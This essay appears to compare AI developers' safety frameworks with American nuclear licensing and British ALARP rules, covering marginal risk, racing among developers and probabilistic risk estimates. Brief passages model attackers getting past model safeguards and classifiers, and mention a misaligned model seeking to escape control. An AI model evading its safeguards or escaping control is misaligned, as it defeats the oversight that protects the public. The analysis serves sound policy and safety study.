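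The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, makes the broader criticism that safety frameworks do not compare the total risk of a developer's work with its expected benefit. A company may pass every test in its framework without asking whether its work is worth the danger. Some of the most worried critics want more cost-benefit analysis, though people often associate it with those who want fewer restrictions. Forecasts of extinction risk show why. The median expert estimates a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, which amounts to 240 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, not counting future generations.

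Anthropic's determination addresses part of this criticism, since the company now at least poses the question and gives its reasons. It doesn't address the rest, because calling the risk "low" and listing good practices doesn't provide a comparison that others could check. Mowshowitz also observes that Anthropic could hardly be objective about whether it should continue. He sees both sides of the argument and thinks much depends on how the company behaves in future.

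### Benefits in Google's and Meta's frameworks

Google accounts for benefits through a proportionality test, which is a judgment about whether a safeguard's burden is reasonable for the risk it would reduce. Under such a test, a company can decline a safeguard that would make a model much less useful for a small gain in safety. The test is narrower than Anthropic's determination. Google can use it to choose among safeguards, but not to settle whether to release a model, because a model with proportionate safeguards could still be too dangerous.

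Google's framework also has an exception for the open release of model weights. Some exception is unavoidable, because the usual requirement to protect weights against theft makes no sense for weights that anyone may download. But mistakes are hardest to correct after an open release, because users can remove a model's safeguards and Google cannot recall the copies. If the benefits of openness can justify such a release, it matters a great deal how carefully Google estimates them.

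Meta's first framework, published in 2025, stressed the benefits of advanced AI and of releasing it openly. It treated these benefits as the reason for building the technology and did not weigh them against the risk of a particular model. In the second version, a model's benefits do not affect its tier, but Meta's executives may consider other factors when they make the final decision, so its usefulness might still help it win approval.

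### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose a company is about to release a model that can help someone make a weapon, but another company's model already gives the same help to anyone who asks. Withholding the new model would prevent little harm, and people would lose its benefits. By this reasoning, a model that is dangerous in absolute terms may still be acceptable.

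Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic has gradually given this argument a larger role in its policy. The first version, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The third makes marginal risk an ordinary part of the analysis, with its own procedure.

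That procedure applies if Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small. Anthropic must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its judgment, set out the benefits of continuing, and say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about its small contribution plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

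Anthropic promises to acknowledge any significant absolute risk, even when its own marginal contribution is small. This is valuable because a company that reported only its marginal risk could leave out serious danger from the industry as a whole. The extra approvals are less certain to matter because they depend on Anthropic's own judgment that the industry's risk is high and that the argument played a "major" role.

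A narrower clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. If every company followed this clause, their safeguards could all weaken to just above the level of the least careful developer's.

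Google may look at other publicly available models when it judges the risk of misuse. If a similar model has been available for a year and nobody has misused it, the threat was probably smaller than people feared, and Google should lower its estimate for its own model. Google could also argue that the threat is as large as ever but that its model makes no difference to it. That argument is about who is responsible for the danger, rather than how dangerous such models are. A reference to other models could support either argument, so a reader needs to know which one Google is making.

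Meta has moved away from marginal reasoning. Its first framework set thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which neither of two equally capable models would do. The second framework sets them according to whether a model could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which it could do even if other models would do the same. Part of the definition of the Critical tier still uses the older phrase, so an equally capable rival model could keep one of Meta's models out of that tier.

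### Five models and one attacker

Suppose that five developers each offer an equally capable model, and that an attacker needs only one of them. As in an earlier example, people attempt a catastrophic attack twice a year, and access to a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 5%. Together the five models add 0.08 expected catastrophes a year. If any one developer withdrew its model, attackers would use another, and the figure would stay at 0.08. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, and the five reported risks would sum to zero despite the added risk.

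Adding benefits makes the failure clearer. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, so that the five models cause an expected loss of 80 a year, and each model brings a benefit of 10 that no other company would supply. Each developer sees a benefit of 10 and no added harm, so continuing passes its own expected-value test. Together, the models bring a benefit of 50 and a loss of 80. Everybody would be better off if all five developers stopped, but no developer can improve the outcome by stopping alone.

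Real models have safeguards, which attackers sometimes get around. The next table assumes that an attacker tries all five models and has the same chance *s* of getting past each one's safeguards, independently of the others. The attacker then gets past at least one model with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)⁵, and the presence of any one model, given the other four, raises that probability by *s*(1 − *s*)⁴.

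| Chance of getting past one model's safeguards | Chance of getting past at least one of five | Amount added by each model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 6.6 percentage points |
| 20% | 67% | 8.2 percentage points |
| 50% | 97% | 3.1 percentage points |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

Once safeguards are weak, weakening them further across the industry reduces every model's marginal risk, which falls to zero when no safeguards work. A developer that relies on marginal risk can therefore most easily justify a release when the industry as a whole is most dangerous. In practice, a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats those of other models, which reduces marginal risk further.

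The result also depends on the order in which companies release their models. The first of the five adds the whole 0.08 and the other four add nothing, though all the models are equally dangerous. If the first developer expects the others to follow within six months, it can claim that it is only bringing the danger forward, and count only half a year's risk. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk takes as given the risks "unavoidably posed" by other AI systems. One company cannot avoid those risks by itself, but the five companies together could, as could a government that regulates all of them.

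One remedy is to give each developer a share of the joint risk. Economists do this with the Shapley value, which averages a participant's contribution over every possible order of arrival. Each of the five models comes first in a fifth of the orders, so its share is 0.016 expected catastrophes a year. That is sixteen times the limit of 0.001 used earlier, which every developer would otherwise be comfortably below. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives the moral argument for this kind of accounting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argues that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm.

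However, a developer's share of responsibility doesn't change the fact that its withdrawal alone would not reduce the danger. A company that chooses by expected value and treats its rivals' conduct as fixed is therefore right to count only the marginal harm from its model. But it must then count only the marginal benefits as well. If attackers can easily switch to another model, most customers probably can too, and the world would lose little of what it gains from Claude or ChatGPT if one of them disappeared. Weighing a model's full benefits against only its marginal harm biases the calculation in the company's favour.

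### Pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for moving away from unconditional commitments is that if one careful developer pauses while its rivals keep going, the world could end up less safe than if it hadn't paused. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest.

A little influence over other developers can matter more than a company's own risk, which strengthens the argument. Suppose that four developers have safeguards that fail 20% of the time and a fifth, more careful developer has safeguards that fail 5% of the time. An attacker who tries all five models gets through 61% of the time, or 59% if the careful developer withdraws. But if the careful developer stays, and its research and example reduce the others' failure rate from 20% to 18%, the attacker gets through only 57%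 of the time, so staying is better than leaving.

Competition from the careful developer could instead make the other four hurry. If their failure rate rises to 22% as a result, the attacker gets through 65% of the time. The argument for staying therefore depends on whether the careful developer makes its rivals safer or more hasty.

Eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and several modelled theirs on it. But the August Risk Report also describes how Anthropic speeds up AI development elsewhere. Competitors train models on Claude's answers, use Claude in their own research and pick up Anthropic's discoveries, while Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole field. Mowshowitz adds that the company's lead has pushed OpenAI in particular to go faster.

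Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real but say the argument omits a benefit of pausing. A company that sacrificed a lot to pause would send a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might prompt governments to act. A company that published a report finding a high risk and went ahead anyway would not have that effect. Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, partly because they had doubted that the company would ever keep it.

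Every developer can also make the same argument, because each can think of itself as the careful one. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing down Astra while Anthropic used Model 2 internally. An analyst quoted by Axios pointed out that if everyone else slowed down and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would probably be first to build artificial general intelligence. Anthropic then held back its newest models in November. That year's pauses were short, and Mowshowitz remarks that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks without losing to China. This is evidence that a company can stop briefly and stay competitive, but not about what would happen if it stopped for a year.

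Anthropic's answer to the collective problem is a set of commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has built or is about to build a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay work as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
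- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

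The first two commitments could prevent some races. In the five-developer example, each company would stop if it knew that the others would, and a public promise to do so is a first step. But the commitments don't cover the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and most of its rivals are careful but one is not. The second commitment no longer binds Anthropic if even one competitor is careless or has safeguards that Anthropic cannot assess. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it promises in the policy to "strongly consider" doing so where its models' safety requires it.

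A rule that bound all five developers would not have this gap, because none of them would have to guess what the others were doing. Williams and Freund conclude that if collective action really is the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026. According to the policy, the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably to have outside bodies judge every leading developer's safety arguments.

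## How nuclear regulators combine safety goals with cost-benefit tests

Outside regulators already judge whether nuclear power is safe enough. In the United States, commercial reactors need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC uses both a limit and a cost-benefit test, but for different decisions. Every plant must provide "adequate protection" to the public, whatever that costs. Once a plant does so, the NRC can generally demand further safety improvements only if they are substantial and worth their cost. Alongside these legal rules, the NRC has numerical goals for how much risk a plant may add to the lives of people nearby.

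### The safety goals of 1986

For decades American nuclear regulators had no figure for acceptable risk. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required adequate protection without defining it, and regulators relied on cautious assumptions about a set of hypothetical accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state its safety philosophy more clearly. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the seven years of drafting that followed. The final policy statement, issued in 1986, has not changed since.

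It contains two goals in words. A nuclear plant should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on any individual. The risk to society should be no greater than, or at least comparable to, that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives support these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
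- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

The NRC chose 0.1% so that people would have no special reason to worry about living near a plant. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so the figure is a judgment about what should reassure people rather than a measurement of where danger begins.

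The safety goals take benefits into account by comparing nuclear plants with other power plants. In 1980 the NRC's expert advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours. It proposed that a nuclear plant producing the same electricity should cause at most ten delayed cancer deaths, and preferably fewer than two. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that AI companies consider benefits when setting a threshold.

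### From a neighbour's risk to a reactor's

White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, retraces the arithmetic behind the numerical objectives. The NRC put an American's yearly risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 and of fatal cancer at about 2 in 1,000. The plant may add 0.1% of each:

accidents: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in 2 million

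cancer: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or one in 500,000

These limits are fractions of other risks, so they change when those risks do. Recalculating the accident limit from 2022 figures that include drug overdoses would raise it to 6.8 × 10⁻⁷. The rise in overdose deaths would therefore allow a plant to impose about a third more risk on its neighbours. White doubts that overdoses should count, since the objective refers to accidents to which people are generally exposed.

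A neighbour's risk depends on the weather and the speed of evacuation as well as on the reactor. NRC staff therefore derived two targets for the plant itself. One limits how often the reactor core may suffer serious damage. The other limits large early releases, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. To find each target, the staff divided the permitted risk by the chance that the accident would kill a given neighbour. They took those chances, 3% for prompt death and 0.4% for cancer, from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia:

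large early release: 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.03 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, rounded down to 10⁻⁵ a year

core damage: 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.004 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, rounded down to 10⁻⁴ a year

The working targets are therefore one large early release in 100,000 years of a reactor's operation and one core damage accident in 10,000 years. The derivation is cautious. For cancer, the staff assumed that every core damage accident would break open the containment, the structure that holds radioactive material in, and do as much harm as the worst case in the study. That worst case accounted for only about 0.2% of Surry's estimated cancer risk. But all the figures come from one plant, and White points out that data from another would produce different targets.

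A working target can also fail to match the goal it serves. The 1986 statement suggested limiting the chance of a "large release" to one in a million a year, and NRC staff spent years trying to define the term. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC abandoned the effort. AI developers' capability thresholds are also working targets, since they stand in for risk. But without a risk limit to compare them with, nobody can check whether a threshold is far too strict or far too lax.

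The nuclear objectives limit the risk to each person, not the total number of deaths, so an AI version would also have to limit total harm. A cancer risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year means 0.02 expected deaths a year among 10,000 neighbours, and 2 among a million. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone. If each of eight billion people faced the permitted accident risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, the expected toll would be 4,000 deaths a year, and a one-in-2-million yearly chance of human extinction would meet the limit. The NRC's advisory committee proposed limiting total harm from reactors in 1980. It also wanted to give accidents with many early deaths slightly more weight than the same number of deaths spread over small accidents.

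### When the NRC may consider cost

The NRC's power to consider cost depends on a lawsuit about backfits, which are changes it orders at plants it has already licensed. In 1985 the agency adopted a rule requiring most backfits to be worth their cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that campaigns on nuclear safety, sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act did not allow the agency to consider cost in these decisions.

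The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed but struck down the rule anyway. Its opinion in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) divides safety measures into two tiers. The NRC must determine what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, without considering cost at either stage. Adequate protection does not mean zero risk, so further improvements are always possible, and the NRC may use strict cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to require them. The court struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC had interpreted it as letting cost influence what counted as adequate. One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, declined to join the discussion of adequate protection because the two sides did not disagree about it.

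According to an NRC account of the rule, the agency issued a clearer version in 1988, which excludes cost from any decision that defines or ensures adequate protection. ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989) reports that the court upheld the new version the following year.

The 1987 opinion also relied on a 1973 decision about the Maine Yankee plant, in which the NRC's predecessor refused to weigh a reactor's benefits against its risks, reasoning that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". This is a good short defence of threshold rules. Demand for electricity may be a reason to accept more danger, but it is not evidence that the danger is smaller, and the agency held that the legal test concerned only the danger.

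The backfit rule sets two tests for improvements beyond adequate protection. The change must substantially increase safety, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. These costs include the value of the electricity the plant doesn't produce while it is shut.

The NRC assigns a dollar value to avoided radiation dose so that it can compare safety benefits with costs. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and a person-rem is one rem received by one person, or a tenth of a rem received by each of ten people. In 1983 the NRC adopted a trial value of $1,000 for each person-rem avoided. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, its staff used $2,000 in a study of filtered vents for reactor containments, then repeated the calculation with $4,000.

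Suppose an upgrade would reduce the yearly chance of an accident by 1 in 100,000, and the accident would expose the public to 5 million person-rem. The upgrade avoids an expected 50 person-rem a year. At $2,000 per person-rem, that is worth $100,000 a year, or $2 million over 20 years if future benefits count as much as present ones. An upgrade costing $3 million would fail the cost test but pass at $4,000 per person-rem. A full analysis would also count the property damage avoided.

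Even then, the upgrade might not count as substantial. NRC guidance treats a cut in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 a year as clearly substantial, and this cut is a tenth of that size. An expected-value rule would require every upgrade that was worth its cost and no others. American law, by contrast, requires measures needed for adequate protection even if they cost more than they are worth, and it can prevent the NRC from ordering small improvements that would be worth their cost.

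The two-tier structure only loosely resembles a numerical threshold. Adequate protection is binding but has no numerical definition, and the NRC normally presumes that a plant provides it if the plant complies with the agency's detailed regulations. The safety goals are numerical, but the NRC uses them mainly to judge whether its regulations are good enough. In 1990 the commissioners decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. They later rejected a staff proposal to make the health objectives a requirement for new types of reactor, and asked instead for a risk measure that each applicant would propose and justify.

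The 1987 ruling prevents the NRC from giving cost as a reason when it decides what protection is "adequate," which constrains an agency that must explain its decisions. But "adequate" is a matter of judgment, so commissioners could still consider cost without mentioning it.

### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

The probabilities come from probabilistic risk assessment, a method that breaks a rare accident into more common failures. An analyst starts with an event that could cause an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, and draws an event tree that branches at each safety system according to whether it works. For each system, the analyst then draws a fault tree, which works backwards from the system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

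Suppose that a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, that each of its two backup generators fails to start 2% of the time, and that operators fail to restore power before the core overheats in 10% of cases. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of core damage by this route is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

Analysts can estimate this figure without observing a meltdown because power cuts and generator failures are common enough to count. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. If contaminated fuel or some other shared fault disables both generators 0.1% of the time, the chance of losing both rises from 0.04% to about 0.14%, and the chance of core damage rises to 7 × 10⁻⁶.

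Adding up the frequencies of all the routes to core damage gives the core damage frequency. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* calls this calculation a Level 1 assessment. A Level 2 assessment estimates how often radioactive material would escape from the containment, and a Level 3 assessment estimates the harm to people and property. The NRC can therefore use a Level 1 assessment to compare a plant with the core damage target, without predicting how many people an accident would kill.

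### Predicted and actual accidents

The same NRC guidance reports estimates for 61 American reactors, most of them from 2008 or later. Their core damage frequencies range from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ a year, with a mean of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the target. The mean frequency of large early releases is 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, but the highest estimate is 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the target. A reactor above the target does not have to close, but under the approach NRC staff proposed in 1997, its owner should request only plant changes that reduce the risk or leave it the same.

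The accident record looks worse than the predictions. The comparison below uses rounded figures for operating experience and counts only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima. It leaves out partial fuel melts at several early reactors.

| | Reactor-years of operation | Reactors with core damage | Observed yearly rate | Number expected at 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year |
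|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 5,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.25 |
| World | About 20,000 | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |

The American record is weak evidence against the estimates. If the true rate were 5 × 10⁻⁵, there would still be a 22% chance of at least one accident in 5,000 reactor-years. The worldwide record looks like stronger evidence, but less so if the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident because a single tsunami caused them all. At the same rate, the chance of five or more reactor meltdowns worldwide would be only 0.4%, while the chance of three or more separate accidents would be 8%. The worldwide record also includes a Soviet design and many years before plants made improvements, while the predictions are for American plants after those improvements.

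The record shows at most that reactors as a whole have been more dangerous than a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ core damage accidents per reactor per year would suggest. It cannot show whether today's American estimates are right. A fleet of about 94 reactors with that rate would have about one core damage accident every two centuries.

A comparison by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) gives another reason to distrust the exact figures. It looked at Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In the original calculations, Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but in later ones it was only twice as likely. When estimates for similar plants can shift that much, it is hard to rely on them to distinguish between targets that differ by a factor of ten.

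The safety goals also leave out much of the harm from accidents. The Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, but the American goals concern only deaths and set no limit on contaminated land. After Fukushima, NRC staff gave the commissioners the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage. The commissioners instead chose to update the agency's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which already included such losses.

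### The comparison with AI frameworks

| Step | American nuclear plants | AI developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Adequate protection by law, with numerical goals as a guide | Mostly capability thresholds, with no published maximum probability for a given severity |
| Estimate | Frequencies built up from failures of equipment and people | Capability tests and expert judgment, with a few published ranges of probability |
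| Regulator | The NRC licenses each plant and can order changes | The developer approves its own model, while some governments enforce rules about its framework |
| Benefits | Excluded from adequate protection, and included beyond it as lost output | Excluded from most capability thresholds, but included in some later decisions |

Who makes the decision may matter more than which formula they use. A plant owner may calculate the risk, but the NRC decides whether the plant is acceptable. An AI developer usually calculates the risk of its own product and also decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it weighs benefits too, it has to put a value on that product.

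Google's proportionality test is similar to the backfit rule, since both depend on whether a safeguard is worth its burden. But the NRC applies its test only to improvements beyond adequate protection, whereas no outside body first establishes that Google's model is safe enough. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination has no equivalent in American reactor licensing, because the Maine Yankee decision ruled out that kind of weighing.

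Anthropic could reply that it is easier for a regulator to ignore benefits when licensing reactors. If the NRC refuses a licence, people can get electricity from another kind of plant, but there may be no other source for the medical or scientific advances expected from AI. This is a fair objection to applying the nuclear rule to the whole AI industry, but it is much less persuasive for a single model, because customers can often get similar benefits from a competitor.

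### Missing data and deliberate attackers

The main objection to using nuclear methods for AI is that engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, while AI developers have no comparable records of how models fail. A terrorist using a model would also look for ways around a safety system, whereas pumps fail by accident. Defenders of numerical limits reply that early reactor estimates were also poor, and that regulators improved the estimates by using them.

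The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full assessment of American reactors, was more useful for finding weak points than for stating the total risk. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year. In 1978, an expert review found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study had also identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of danger, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island two months later.

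Later studies found failures that the first had largely missed. A later NRC assessment lists leaking pump seals, hidden dependencies between systems, and shared causes that disable several parts at once. It also lists new ways to stop an accident in progress. After 1988 the NRC asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses, which led to 74 risk assessments covering 106 plants.

But even the earliest reactor studies had data on how often individual parts failed. AI developers could collect similar data for some of their safeguards. An event tree for a biological attack could branch at the model's refusal, the classifier that checks its answer and the monitoring that leads to an account ban, and testers could measure how often each one fails. Shared causes of failure would be a severe problem, because a single trick may get past both the model and the classifier. The tree would be much less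 useful for a misaligned model, since developers cannot yet list the internal faults that would make it seek to escape control. Developers also have less time to collect data before a design is obsolete, because models change within months while a reactor runs for decades.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) excluded sabotage from its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Instead, it requires plants to defend themselves against a "design basis threat", which specifies the attackers' numbers, weapons and skills. Like an AI capability threshold, this requirement does not depend on a prediction of how often attacks will happen.

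Regulators can weaken such a standard by relaxing its specification. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* objects to security rules that the NRC proposed in June 2026. By its account, guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than Three Mile Island did, and plant owners could replace their armed response forces with local police.

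The nuclear precedent supports making AI risk estimates before they are reliable, but not using them to decide whether a model may go ahead. While its own risk estimates were poor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its detailed engineering rules and required several independent layers of protection. An AI regulator that followed its example would do the same and use early estimates to find the weakest safeguard.

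### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and speed up licensing. The NRC has since proposed changes to several rules related to the safety goals.

On 1 July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which is closely related to the British ALARP standard. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported that the dose limits would stay the same. Those limits are based on a model in which even a small dose carries some risk of cancer. Under the old wording, a plant had to reduce exposure below the limit where it reasonably could. Removing that requirement would move radiation protection closer to a bare threshold, under which any dose below the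 limit is acceptable even if reducing it further would cost little.

A second proposal, published the same day, covers reactor licensing. In an NRC summary, Chairman Ho Nieh said it would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Owners may already make some changes to a plant without the NRC's approval if the changes increase risk no more than minimally. One provision would let owners use numerical risk criteria to show that they meet this condition, according to Balch & Bingham's *NRC proposes changes to reactor licensing regs* (2026). Risk estimates would then have more influence, and an optimistic one could let an owner avoid a review.

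The first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order, in October 2026, was narrower. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that companies seeking a commercial licence may now use test data and analyses from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorised. The NRC must still evaluate the safety of each commercial project itself.

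An executive order cannot amend the Atomic Energy Act. Unless Congress changes the law or a court reinterprets it, the NRC still may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. But it can change how much protection it considers adequate, as long as it justifies the change by safety rather than cost.

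## ALARP: reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

American nuclear law treats adequate protection separately from cost, whereas British law considers safety and cost together in a single duty. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and they may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces this duty in most of the dangerous industries, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces it at nuclear sites.

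### From a coal mine to a general duty

The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Board argued that it would cost too much to shore up every roadway in its mines. It lost, partly because it had not shown how the cost compared with the danger. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may forgo a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". The owner must make this assessment before an accident happens.

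The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the duty to all employers, who must protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". ALARP is the everyday name for this duty, according to the UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*. Breaking it is a crime, and an accused employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The employer therefore loses when the evidence is unclear. Similarly, Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards when staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold.

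### Three regions of risk

The 1974 Act contains no figure for acceptable risk. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE did so the next year, dividing risk into three regions. In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the scheme to other industries.

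| Region | Yearly chance of death for a worker | Yearly chance of death for a member of the public | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or, in most cases, stop |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Take every measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
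| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Still take reasonable measures, though inspectors will not press for more |

The boundaries are somewhat flexible. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for public consultation, calls the upper boundary the "basic safety level". A plant whose risk exceeds this level may continue operating if no reasonable improvement is available in the short term and there is a clear plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, ONR considers shutting it down. The risk framework has no legal force of its own, although the law sets separate limits on radiation doses. Below the lower boundary, the employer's legal duty still applies, although inspectors focus elsewhere.

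### Accidents that kill many people

Unlike the American safety goals, ONR's framework also covers the total number of deaths. It has separate boundaries for accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 or more people: an upper one of 1 in 100,000 a year and a lower one of 1 in 10 million. The count includes people who would die of cancer years later and far from the plant. But the same boundaries apply whether an accident would kill 100 people or 100,000.

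Engineers can distinguish between disasters of different sizes with an F-N curve, a chart of the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill at least *N* people. They compare the curve with a limit line, usually of the form

*F*(*N*) ≤ *k*/*Nᵃ*

where *k* sets the height of the line and *a* sets how quickly the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. In 2001 HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should count as intolerable if its chance was above 1 in 5,000 a year. If *a* is 1, a line through that point has a *k* of 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. The table applies this line to an imaginary site with three possible accidents.

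| Deaths in the accident | Accidents of this size per 10,000 years | Accidents with at least this many deaths per 10,000 years | Limit per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The site meets the limit at 10 and 100 deaths but is at twice the limit at 1,000. Its owner should work on the largest accident, which also causes about two-thirds of the expected deaths. The Dutch nuclear rule is stricter about large accidents, with an *a* of 2. F-N limits can conflict with expected-utility theory, even though they account for both the size and the probability of an accident.

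An AI regulator could not simply extend HSE's line and would have to choose and defend another. At eight billion deaths, HSE's line would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 800 billion. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 works out to about 1 in 20,000 a year, 40 million times that limit. HSE meant its figure for single industrial sites, and nobody could show that a new technology met a limit that low.

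### A measure that fails cost-benefit analysis

Suppose that an accident at a chemical works would kill 100 neighbours and has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. If the same 100 people would die whenever it happened, each of them faces a risk at the edge of the unacceptable region. A new safety system would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000 for 20 years. The expected number of lives saved is

100 × (1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 20 = 0.18.

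If we value a life at £2 million, which is close to the figure the Treasury uses, the system is worth £360,000. In a plain cost-benefit analysis, the owner should pay up to that amount for it.

Under ALARP, the owner multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor. The Act does not contain one, but Fingleton (2025) reports in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that the nuclear industry uses a factor of 10 at the upper boundary and 1 at the lower. With a factor of 10, the duty covers measures that cost up to £3.6 million.

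| Cost of the system | Plain cost-benefit analysis | ALARP with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| £300,000 | Buy it | Buy it |
| £1 million | Refuse it | Buy it |
| £4 million | Refuse it | May refuse it |

The duty requires less spending as the works becomes safer. Once the owner has installed the system, a second one that cut the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million for 20 years would save only 0.018 expected lives, worth £36,000. Even if the factor stayed at 10, the owner could refuse to pay more than £360,000 for it.

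### Neither a pure threshold nor pure expected value

ALARP differs from an expected-value rule because its disproportion factor falls as the risk falls. If the factor never changed, ALARP would be an expected-value rule that places a high value on life. A constant factor of 10, for example, would have the same effect as valuing each life at £20 million instead of £2 million.

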